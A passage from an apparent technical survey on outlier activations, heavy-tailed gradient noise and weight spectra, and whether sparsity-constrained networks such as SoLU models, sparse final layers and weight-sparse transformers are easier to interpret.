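Sinks can exist without massive activations, and the largest activations occurred in a model with few sinks. The usual association between the two depends on the architecture and the training data. AdamW was the baseline optimiser throughout, so Adam alone doesn't produce activations in the thousands. A model whose largest activation is 153 could still have a privileged basis, though, because that depends on how large the other coordinates are. Outliers don't require a gated MLP either, since they also developed in models with ordinary MLP blocks, purely linear blocks or only attention layers. The largest activations in the last two were only about 690 and 640.

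### Heavy tails and the meaning of an axis

High kurtosis over coordinates shows that the axes differ from random directions, but not that any axis represents a property of the input. Outliers depend on the optimiser and can disappear without a loss of performance, which would be surprising if they were simply the model's most important features.

Many outlier coordinates also lack lifetime sparsity. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input and at every position in the text. Like the badly scaled unit in the earlier example, such a coordinate can dominate the kurtosis over coordinates without being heavy-tailed over inputs. If its value also hardly changes between inputs, it works more like a constant than a detector.

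He and colleagues relate outliers to how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. Let $x_a$ be the vector of token $a$, with $n$ tokens, $d$ coordinates and activations scaled so that their average square is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \mathrm{Kurt} + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b} (x_a \cdot x_b)^2,$$

where Kurt is their version of kurtosis and $C_{ij}$ is the product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ summed over tokens. If all tokens have nearly the same vector, the right-hand side is large, so either kurtosis or the terms that link different coordinates must be large too. In one 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the one where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. But a rotation leaves the right-hand side unchanged while it alters the kurtosis. Similar tokens can therefore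 produce a high kurtosis only if something, such as Adam, also lines up their common direction with an axis.

Massive activations, by contrast, can be sparse and heavy-tailed over inputs as well. A coordinate that is huge on the first token of every 1,024-token text and close to zero elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 1,000 over tokens, so ranking coordinates by kurtosis would put it near the top. It responds to something identifiable, the token being first, but this is hardly an independent cause of the text's content.

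Which coordinates become outliers is also mostly chance. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found the three largest coordinates on the sink token at positions 357, 130 and 966 in one training run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. In the run they followed over time, the three largest had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

A stream with a kurtosis of 3 can still have interpretable features. The shared-rotation model performed as well as the original even though its stream had no outliers, and its features may lie along directions other than the axes. Whether an axis has a meaning depends on which inputs it responds to and whether people find it clearer than a randomly rotated one.

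### Outliers that do a job

A model can still come to rely on an artefact of training. When McClendon and colleagues set the three largest coordinates to zero at an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-410m, the share of attention going to the sink fell by 0.08. Zeroing only one of the three lowered it by at most 0.015, and zeroing random coordinates had a negligible effect. They also cite earlier work in which removing massive activations made models worse.

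The outliers seem to act almost like a fixed bias. According to McClendon and colleagues, the 2024 paper that defined massive activations found that they don't form if attention has explicit trainable biases. Sun and colleagues' gated models fit this account, since a gate lets a head reduce its output directly instead of sending its attention to an empty token. Another proposal, by Barbero and colleagues in 2025, is that sinks stop the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar as attention mixes them over many layers.

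Massive activations may also help during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that a token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides these gradients by the size of the token's vector, so a very large vector limits them. When the researchers reduced these gradients directly, massive activations became much smaller while the attention sinks remained. A control that changed only the gradients had the same effect.

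McClendon and colleagues confirmed in a 51-million-parameter model that the gradient at the sink token falls in proportion to the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, and removing other large coordinates affected the gradient in the same way. When they suppressed the largest coordinate and resumed training, it grew back. A group of large coordinates therefore reduces the gradient together, and explaining this effect requires studying the group instead of assigning a meaning to each axis.

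## Heavy-tailed gradient noise and weight spectra

The outlier coordinates of the residual stream are heavy-tailed mostly in the loose sense of having high kurtosis. Researchers have also reported power laws, which are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, in the gradients and weights of neural networks. A vector whose entries follow a power law can be close to sparse, because a few very large values can make up most of its length. The power law may be over the values one weight takes during training, all the weights in a layer, or the eigenvalues of a weight matrix. These have different consequences, but papers often switch between them.

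### The tail index

A variable $X$ has a power-law tail with *tail index* $a$ if, for large $t$,

$$P(|X| > t) \approx c\,t^{-a}.$$

Values ten times as large are ten times as rare when $a = 1$ and a thousand times as rare when $a = 3$. The average of $|X|^p$ is finite only if $p$ is below $a$, so the variance is infinite when $a$ is 2 or less.

To see the connection with sparsity, we can sort a vector of 10,000 values by size. If the values follow a power law, the $k$-th largest is roughly proportional to $k^{-1/a}$. The table gives the ten largest values' share of the vector's squared length.

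| Tail index $a$ | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 7% |
| Gaussian values, for comparison | 1.3% |

As the tail index $a$ approaches zero, the largest value accounts for nearly all of the total, as in a list with one nonzero entry. When $a$ is 2 or more, the share of the ten largest values shrinks towards zero as the list grows, as it does for Gaussian values. Between 0 and 2, $a$ therefore measures how sparse the list is without a cutoff for which values count as zero.

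A sum of many independent variables with the same tail index below 2, and therefore infinite variance, approaches a *stable distribution* with that index instead of a Gaussian. This matters for ICA, which looks for non-Gaussian directions because mixing normally makes data more Gaussian. If the sources share a symmetric stable distribution, any mixture of them has the same distribution up to scale, so its tail index is the same as that of a single source.

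### How multiplicative noise produces a power law

Near a minimum of the loss, one step of SGD changes a weight $w$ approximately as

$$w' = m\,w + b.$$

The multiplier is $m = 1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ is the curvature of the loss on the current minibatch. The curvature varies slightly between minibatches, so $m$ is random. The added term $b$ is also random.

In the earlier example of multiplicative noise, each step multiplied a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the number almost always ended up close to zero. The term $b$ prevents this by moving the weight away from zero. The weight usually stays small, but there is about a one in a thousand chance that ten steps in a row all multiply it by 1.5, which makes it 58 times larger.

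Suppose the weight has settled into a steady distribution with $P(|w| > t) \approx c\,t^{-a}$. For a very large weight $b$ is negligible, so $|w'|$ exceeds $t$ when $|w|$ exceeds $t/|m|$. Averaging over $m$ gives

$$P(|w'| > t) \approx c\,t^{-a}\,\mathbb{E}|m|^a.$$

The distribution is steady, so this must equal $c\,t^{-a}$, and the tail index is the positive solution of $\mathbb{E}|m|^a = 1$. For multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the solution is $a = 1$, so the weight has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance. For multipliers of 1.2 and 0.5, the equation becomes $1.2^a + 0.5^a = 2$, which gives $a \approx 3.6$, so the variance is finite but the kurtosis isn't. If $|m|$ never exceeds 1, the equation has no positive solution and this mechanism produces no power law.

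Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved a version of this for linear regression in which SGD uses every example once. The data can be Gaussian, so the heavy tail comes from the algorithm and not from the inputs. With $d$ independent Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ and minibatches of $B$ examples, the tail index is exactly 2 at a step size of

$$\eta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2B}{\sigma^2(d + B + 1)}.$$

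For $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, the threshold step size is about 0.02 with one example per batch and 0.18 with ten. Steps above the threshold give infinite variance, up to the point where training may no longer converge. The tail index falls as the step size increases and rises as the batch size increases, at least when the index is 1 or more.

In simulations with these 100 inputs, the estimated tail index closely followed the ratio of step size to batch size. With RMSProp instead of SGD, most estimates were near 2, the Gaussian value. In the residual stream, however, RMSProp produces outliers and SGD does not. These results are compatible because the tail index describes the distribution of a weight's final value over many runs, whereas the outliers reflect how one vector's size is spread over its coordinates.

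In language models, gradient noise grows as the weights move, which is one part of the mechanism. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured the variance of minibatch gradients at increasing distances from a language model's starting weights and found that distance was a useful predictor of it. A growing variance is compatible with the recursion above, but the weights could still lack a power-law tail if the multipliers rarely exceed 1.

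### Heavy-tailed weights and pruning

A layer whose weights follow a power law with a low tail index should be easy to prune, since a few weights account for most of its norm. *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) proved this for networks in which, as the network grows, the weights in each layer become independent and share a power-law distribution with a tail index below 2. With high probability, a large enough network of this kind can be pruned to any chosen fraction of its weights, however small, while keeping the error below any chosen level. The error is the norm of the removed weights divided by the norm of all the weights, and when it is small, pruning changes the network's output only slightly.

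Independence is essential because the theory of multiplicative noise describes one weight over many training histories, whereas pruning depends on all the weights after a single history. If the weights are independent and identically distributed, the distribution of one weight over many histories is also the distribution of all the weights after one history. In experiments with fully connected and convolutional networks, Barsbey and colleagues found that larger ratios of step size to batch size gave heavier tails and more compressible networks. They left a proof that SGD meets both conditions to future work.

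*Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* (Wan, 2023) proves that networks with one hidden layer can end up with compressible weights if SGD is modified to add heavy-tailed noise to the weights at every step. It does not show that ordinary training supplies such noise. Even where the weights are sparse in this sense, these theorems do not address how often a unit is active or what it responds to.

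### The dispute over gradient noise

Heavy-tailed weights could also come directly from heavy-tailed gradients, which would mean that $b$ itself has a power-law tail in the recursion. According to *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), the weights then have a heavy tail after the first step, and the optimiser has little further influence on the tail.

In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed. They defined the noise as the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full-data gradient, and modelled it with a stable distribution. The estimated tail index was below 2 in every image classifier they tested. They suggested that this explains why SGD seems to favour wide minima. Heavy-tailed noise can make the weights jump out of a valley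 in one step, so escape depends mainly on the valley's width rather than its height, which is the main factor when Gaussian noise pushes the weights out gradually.

Critics objected to how Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index. The estimator assumes that the noise is independent across parameters and follows a symmetric stable distribution, which *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) calls a strong assumption. If each parameter's noise is instead exactly Gaussian, but the standard deviations differ and the $k$-th largest is proportional to $k^{-2/3}$, then values pooled from all the parameters have a tail index of 1.5 even though no single parameter's noise is heavy-tailed. This could also explain why Şimşekli and colleagues found that larger batches barely changed the index, since averaging over more examples shrinks every standard deviation by the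 same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022), Xie, Tang and colleagues separated the two kinds of variation. They held a network's weights fixed, computed the gradient on many minibatches of 100 examples, and arranged the results in a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each minibatch. The figures below are for an untrained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters, on CIFAR-10.

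| Values tested together | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, one minibatch | 81.8% of minibatches | 0.3% of minibatches |
| One parameter, all minibatches | 0% of parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

Only the second row describes noise from the choice of minibatch, and it contains no power laws. For about a third of the parameters, the noise fitted neither distribution. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four methods of estimating tails and also found that the noise's tail lay between those of the normal and log-normal distributions, which makes it lighter than any power law. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) adds that the noise cannot have infinite tails because pixel values are bounded. More generally, a finite training set has finitely many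 possible minibatches, so at fixed weights the noise has a largest possible value, and a power law can describe it only over a limited range of sizes.

The discussion has since moved to language models, where the case for heavy tails is stronger. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so some gradients are large only on the few minibatches that contain a rare word. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, report heavy-tailed noise when training GPT-2 and note that noise in vision tasks is typically more concentrated. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on 1.4 billion tokens and obtained results consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. *Open Problem* (2026), which asks whether AdamW works well under heavy-tailed noise, calls such noise ubiquitous in modern machine learning.

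Part of this literature assumes heavy tails instead of testing for them. The theorems of Yu and colleagues require the noise to have a finite $p$-th moment for some $1 < p \le 2$, with a bound that can grow with the gradient. Noise with finite variance also meets this requirement, so the success of an optimiser designed under this assumption isn't evidence that the variance is infinite. The measurements support heavy-tailed noise in language models over the range of sizes observed, and mostly Gaussian noise for individual parameters in small image classifiers at ordinary batch sizes. Neither finding shows whether *weights* become heavy-tailed, because the multiplicative mechanism can produce heavy-tailed weights even with Gaussian data.

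### Power laws in weight spectra

The most widely reported power law concerns the eigenvalues of weight matrices' products $W^\top W$, rather than gradients or individual weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney examined these eigenvalues, collectively called the *spectrum*, for each layer's weight matrix $W$. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of $W$.

An untrained matrix has a predictable spectrum. If a large square matrix has independent random entries, suitably scaled, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2 and stop there. Now add a single pattern, $\theta\,u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and $\theta$ is the pattern's strength. If $\theta$ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the spectrum doesn't reveal the pattern. Above 1, one singular value separates from the rest and moves to

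$$\theta + \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

Mathematicians call this sudden change the *BBP transition*, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. At $\theta = 2$ the isolated value, or *spike*, is at 2.5, and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the true direction $u$ is $1 - 1/\theta^2$, or 0.75. At $\theta = 1.1$ the spike is at 2.009 and the squared cosine is only 0.17, so the singular vector of a barely visible spike is a poor estimate of the direction of the pattern that caused it.

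*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found that, depending on the settings, training left the weight spectrum almost unchanged, added a spike outside its original range, or gave it a heavy tail. When the spike appeared, the weights also aligned with the features of the task. The networks with heavy-tailed spectra also learned features and generalised best. The same transitions occurred with gradient descent on the full data set. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments in which large full-batch steps created a spike and later a heavy tail. Full-batch training has no minibatch noise, so a heavy-tailed spectrum isn't evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise.

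Large pretrained networks usually have heavy-tailed weight spectra. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports power-law fits to the eigenvalues of nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures. The fitted exponent was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of the matrices and below 2 for another 10–20%. This exponent describes the eigenvalue density, which falls off one power faster than the probability of exceeding a given value, so exponents of 2 to 4 correspond to tail indices of 1 to 3.

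A power law can fit a weight spectrum well even if the spectrum doesn't truly follow one. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that other distributions can be impossible to distinguish from a power law in practice, and that a power law with an exponential cut-off can describe weight spectra better.

They also compare possible causes of heavy-tailed spectra. Independent heavy-tailed weights would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, and multiplicative noise in its usual form would produce both, but individual weights in modern trained networks are not heavy-tailed. Power-law correlations in the data could also produce the spectrum, but then different architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and they don't. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a random-matrix model in which the tail depends on the data, on how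 far training has reduced randomness, and on structure in the eigenvectors. The model reproduces heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed individual weights.

### What the fitted exponent predicts

Researchers study these spectra largely because they can help judge a model without any data. Within a family of related models, smaller exponents tend to go with better performance on new data. But *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue were also strong predictors for image models in such comparisons. Part of the exponent's success might therefore reflect the overall size of the weights rather than the shape of the tail. According to the paper, these measures have also lacked a rigorous statistical justification.

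It derives one from the Bayesian *free energy*, a score that is lower for features that explain the training targets better. Under its assumptions, the score depends only on the $m$ eigenvalues $u_i$ of the final layer's $W^\top W$, apart from terms that cancel between models trained on the same data. With the best choice of regularisation it equals

$$\text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } u_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } u_i}.$$

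For eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1 and 1/4, the arithmetic and geometric means are 1.56 and 1, so the second term is 0.22, compared with zero for four equal eigenvalues. A heavier tail therefore isn't automatically better, and Wilson and colleagues derive an optimal heaviness for their family of spectra. In image classifiers, departures from this optimum corresponded to underfitting or overfitting. Language models reached the optimal ratio of two spectral parameters early in training, and later improvement coincided with an increase in one of those parameters.

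The score correlated strongly with accuracy in image models and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. The derivation assumes that the final layer fits its training targets exactly, but large language models often don't reach zero loss, so the derivation may not explain the correlation in those models.

### Why a heavy-tailed spectrum does not identify features

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even if its individual weights are light-tailed. For example, if the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is proportional to $k^{-1/2}$, the eigenvalue density has a power-law exponent of 3, in the middle of the usual range. If the singular vectors point in random directions, each entry is a sum of 1,000 small contributions, and the entries have a kurtosis of 3.00, the Gaussian value. Large and near-zero weights are then no more common than in a Gaussian matrix, so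 the weights are not sparse, and keeping only the largest ones would destroy most of the matrix's structure.

The spectrum also contains no information about individual units. Like the kernel, it doesn't change when the hidden layer's coordinates are rotated, so a layer with one feature per unit can have the same spectrum as a layer in which every unit mixes all the features.

In small models, the singular vector of an isolated spike in the spectrum can point towards a feature the network has learned. But singular vectors are always orthogonal, so they cannot match every feature in superposition, because those features cannot all be orthogonal. A small change in the weights can also mix singular vectors whose singular values are close together, and a heavy-tailed spectrum has many such values below its largest ones. Researchers have to look at the inputs that activate a direction to find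 out whether it has a meaning.

### A conjecture about discrete codes

A 2026 conjecture uses information theory to link heavy-tailed noise to features. When a sender has limited power and the channel adds Gaussian noise, the best signal is continuous, with a Gaussian distribution. Heavy-tailed noise has infinite variance, so power is no longer a natural limit, and under certain other limits the best signal takes only discrete values from a bounded set. If layers communicate through the residual stream and the noise there is heavy-tailed, training might favour discrete codes, which could be why networks appear to have distinct features. Its author gives the conjecture a 30% chance of being usefully true.

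It isn't clear what the noise would be. A trained network normally computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, so the noise would have to be something like interference between features, and gradient measurements don't show how that interference is distributed. The mathematical result also concerns the best possible code, which gradient descent may not find. A discrete code can also be hard to read. For example, two units could represent yes-or-no features A and B, with one unit indicating whether A is present and the other indicating whether exactly one of A and B is present. Both units take only two values, but the second has no simple meaning without the first.

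## Networks trained to be sparse, and whether they are easier to understand

In an ordinary network, sparsity varies along with many other properties, such as a layer's depth and how abstract its features are. If sparse units are easier to name, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can better isolate the effect of sparsity by training two networks that differ only in a constraint that makes one sparse, then comparing how well people can explain each. However, an explanation of the sparse network may not apply to the dense networks that people use.

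### What each constraint makes sparse

An *L1 activity penalty* adds $\lambda\sum_i |a_i|$ to the loss, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. Suppose that without the penalty a unit's best activation is some positive number $t$, and that the loss rises by $(a-t)^2$ if the activation is $a$ instead. With the penalty, the best activation becomes $t - \lambda/2$, or zero if $t$ is below $\lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and an activation of 3 becomes 2.5, so the penalty also shrinks the activations that it doesn't set to zero.

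A *top-k* rule avoids this weakening by keeping the $k$ largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. This fixes population sparsity exactly but doesn't guarantee lifetime sparsity, since the same $k$ units could be active on every input.

| Constraint | What becomes sparse | What the constraint leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| L1 activity penalty | Activations, to a degree that depends on $\lambda$ | All weights |
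| Top-k | Activations: at most $k$ nonzero units per input | All weights, and how often each unit wins |
| Softmax linear units | Activations, approximately: large ones suppress small ones | All weights |
| Sparse final layer | Weights between the last hidden layer and the output | All earlier layers |
| Sparse weights | Nearly all weights in the network | Activations |

None of these constraints requires a unit to have a meaning, so it takes experiments to find out whether they make a network easier to understand. In the small models discussed earlier, an L1 penalty removed superposition and raised the loss, but unrelated features could still end up on the same neuron by chance.

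### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP blocks of transformers. The usual function, GELU, is roughly $x$ times an S-shaped function of $x$, and it treats each neuron separately. The *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, makes the neurons of a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

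A feature that gives four neurons the inputs $(4,0,0,0)$ passes through the function almost intact, with outputs $(3.79,0,0,0)$. A feature of the same length spread evenly as $(2,2,2,2)$ produces an output of 0.5 on each neuron, so its length falls from 4 to 1. The function therefore favours features that sit on a single neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, as one would expect if ordinary models benefit from superposition. Adding layer normalisation after the SoLU removed this disadvantage. Models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, then performed like ordinary models at most about 5% smaller or larger.

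Members of the research team compared the neurons by looking at the text snippets that activated each one most strongly, typically 20 per neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of ten models (a SoLU model and a baseline at each of five sizes).

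In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues rated 60 neurons per model, so this nine-point difference is about one standard error and could be chance. They suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU, which scored about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the one with SoLU.

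The normalisation is also the source of their main worry. The denominator in SoLU is the same for every neuron, so it cancels when layer normalisation rescales the vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x}).$$

The raters saw the activations before normalisation, when a feature spread over many neurons is small. Normalisation can then scale the feature back up before later layers receive it. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to see while hiding others in small activations that the raters never looked at. Elhage and colleagues report theoretical and empirical evidence for this but still consider SoLU a net gain.

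They later became more pessimistic about the rating method. As in the small models, a neuron's strongest activations may show only its main feature, so an architecture that favours large, clean activations can score well without having more monosemantic neurons.

Some individual neurons passed a harder test, which checked whether their effect on the output matched the label suggested by their inputs. In a one-layer model, each neuron's effect on the output is linear apart from normalisation, so the researchers could read off which next tokens it made more likely. One neuron was active on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. It raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, which fits the label "base64".

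### Fewer inputs to the final decision

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units below it. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, each sum has 2,048 terms. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the rest of the network as it was and refitted only this layer, with the *elastic net* penalty

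$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

on its weights $\beta$. Its L1 term sets many of them to exactly zero. On ImageNet, about 20 units per class were enough for an accurate classifier.

Sparsity helps when one explains a classifier by its most important units. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with only the $k$ units with the largest weights, and again with only the remaining units.

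| Task | Final layer | All units | Top $k$ only | All but the top $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $k=10$ | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, $k=10$ | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places, ten types of scene, $k=10$ | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places, ten types of scene, $k=10$ | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film review sentiment, $k=5$ | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
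| Film review sentiment, $k=5$ | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

For sentiment, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, the top five units of the dense layer are nearly useless on their own, and the classifier hardly depends on them, so describing them would explain almost nothing about how it makes predictions. In the sparse layer, the top five units account for all of the classifier's accuracy. Sparsity reduced accuracy slightly for ImageNet and sentiment, but by about six points for scenes.

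In the user study, people recruited online saw visualisations of five units that the final layer used for an unnamed class, along with each unit's weight. They then chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class. Over about 1,000 tasks, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They did equally well when the right answer was an image of something else that the model had mistaken for the class, so they were predicting the model's scores and not just recognising an object.

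Both layers take the same frozen units as input, so the study can't show that sparsity made any unit more interpretable. Five units are a quarter of those that a typical sparse class score depends on, but a tiny fraction of those behind a dense score. The sparse layer may also select units that are easier to recognise. People did understand the decision better with the sparse layer, and this had a practical use. In a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had retrained to remove its bias against certain groups, words for religions and nationalities counted in the sparse layer as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.48, just under the threshold for toxic.

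### Training with almost every weight at zero

Making only the final layer sparse does not simplify the computation below it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the whole network sparse. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every optimiser step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training, reaching about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough.

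Limiting the number of nonzero weights is meant to discourage the network from spreading a feature over many coordinates. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read a feature that is spread over 100 coordinates of the residual stream, but only one if the feature has its own coordinate. A top-k rule also limited activations to one in four at each point where a layer reads or writes. This moderate limit helped, but stricter ones worsened the tradeoff between loss and interpretability.

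To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

For each task, they then searched for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the model that can do the task without the rest. The circuit's *nodes* are single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single coordinates that a layer reads or writes. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search gives each node an on–off switch and trains the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text rather than at zero, a procedure called *mean ablation*.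 The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model, when the two models had similar loss on code in general. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. Two groups of ten nodes have 100 edges between them in a dense model, where they are fully connected, and far fewer in a sparse model, which has lost most of its weights. But the circuits were also small enough to read, and switching off only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

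### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and following it requires some detail about how attention works. An attention head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token it can attend to. The product of the query and a token's key determines how much attention that token receives, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention.

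1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is a positive constant. The opening mark has the largest key, so the head attends to it.
4. The head outputs that token's value. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative one a closing single mark.

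Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number on all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the claim is a good approximation but not exact. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of its nodes were monosemantic over the whole training distribution.

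The circuit for nested lists allowed a stronger test than whether its description looks sensible, because the description predicts an unexpected error in the unpruned model. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than a single bracket over ten. The unpruned model did make this mistake, closing long nested lists with one bracket, and so did dense models of similar ability.

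This second circuit was also less tidy. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more edges. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

### Capability, size and cost

Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but raised its loss on code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. But the team couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

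Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

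The optimiser may add to the difficulty. Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026), in *HORST*, argue that Adam tends to even out the sizes of weights, whereas sparsity requires concentrating magnitude in a few of them. Their claim is about weights, so it doesn't conflict with Adam's role in creating large outliers among activations. They combined Adam's step with one based on the hyperbolic entropy, the function that favours small L1 norms in diagonal linear networks. This produced better sparse transformers than AdamW at every sparsity level they tried.

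Weight sparsity also raised the kurtosis of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that activations become sparser too, but outlier coordinates can also raise kurtosis.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

A replication from February 2026 confirmed the main finding but cast doubt on what it means. The researcher trained weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories and pruned them to find the circuits for three tasks. In the two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, one with a single named person and one with two, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, counted in nodes rather than edges. In the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher ran four further tests of whether the full model works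 in the same way as the circuits.

The first test used ordinary prompts, such as "when Leo went home," but set a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A good model of English would not do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes.

Pruning can produce new behaviour because nodes in the full model may cancel each other out. If one node adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, the pair has no effect, but pruning the second raises the score by 5. A search over thousands of nodes can find combinations that produce almost any behaviour.

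The second test compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, so the circuit lacked a step that the full model uses. The circuit worked only because its value nodes were nearly inactive except on names.

Comparing single nodes gave similar results. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

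The last test checked whether the circuits generalise. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. If the two people always differ in gender, choosing the opposite of the *second* name's gender works equally well. The researcher pruned the model 100 times on prompts where the genders differed, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On prompts where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero, so they had followed the wrong rule.

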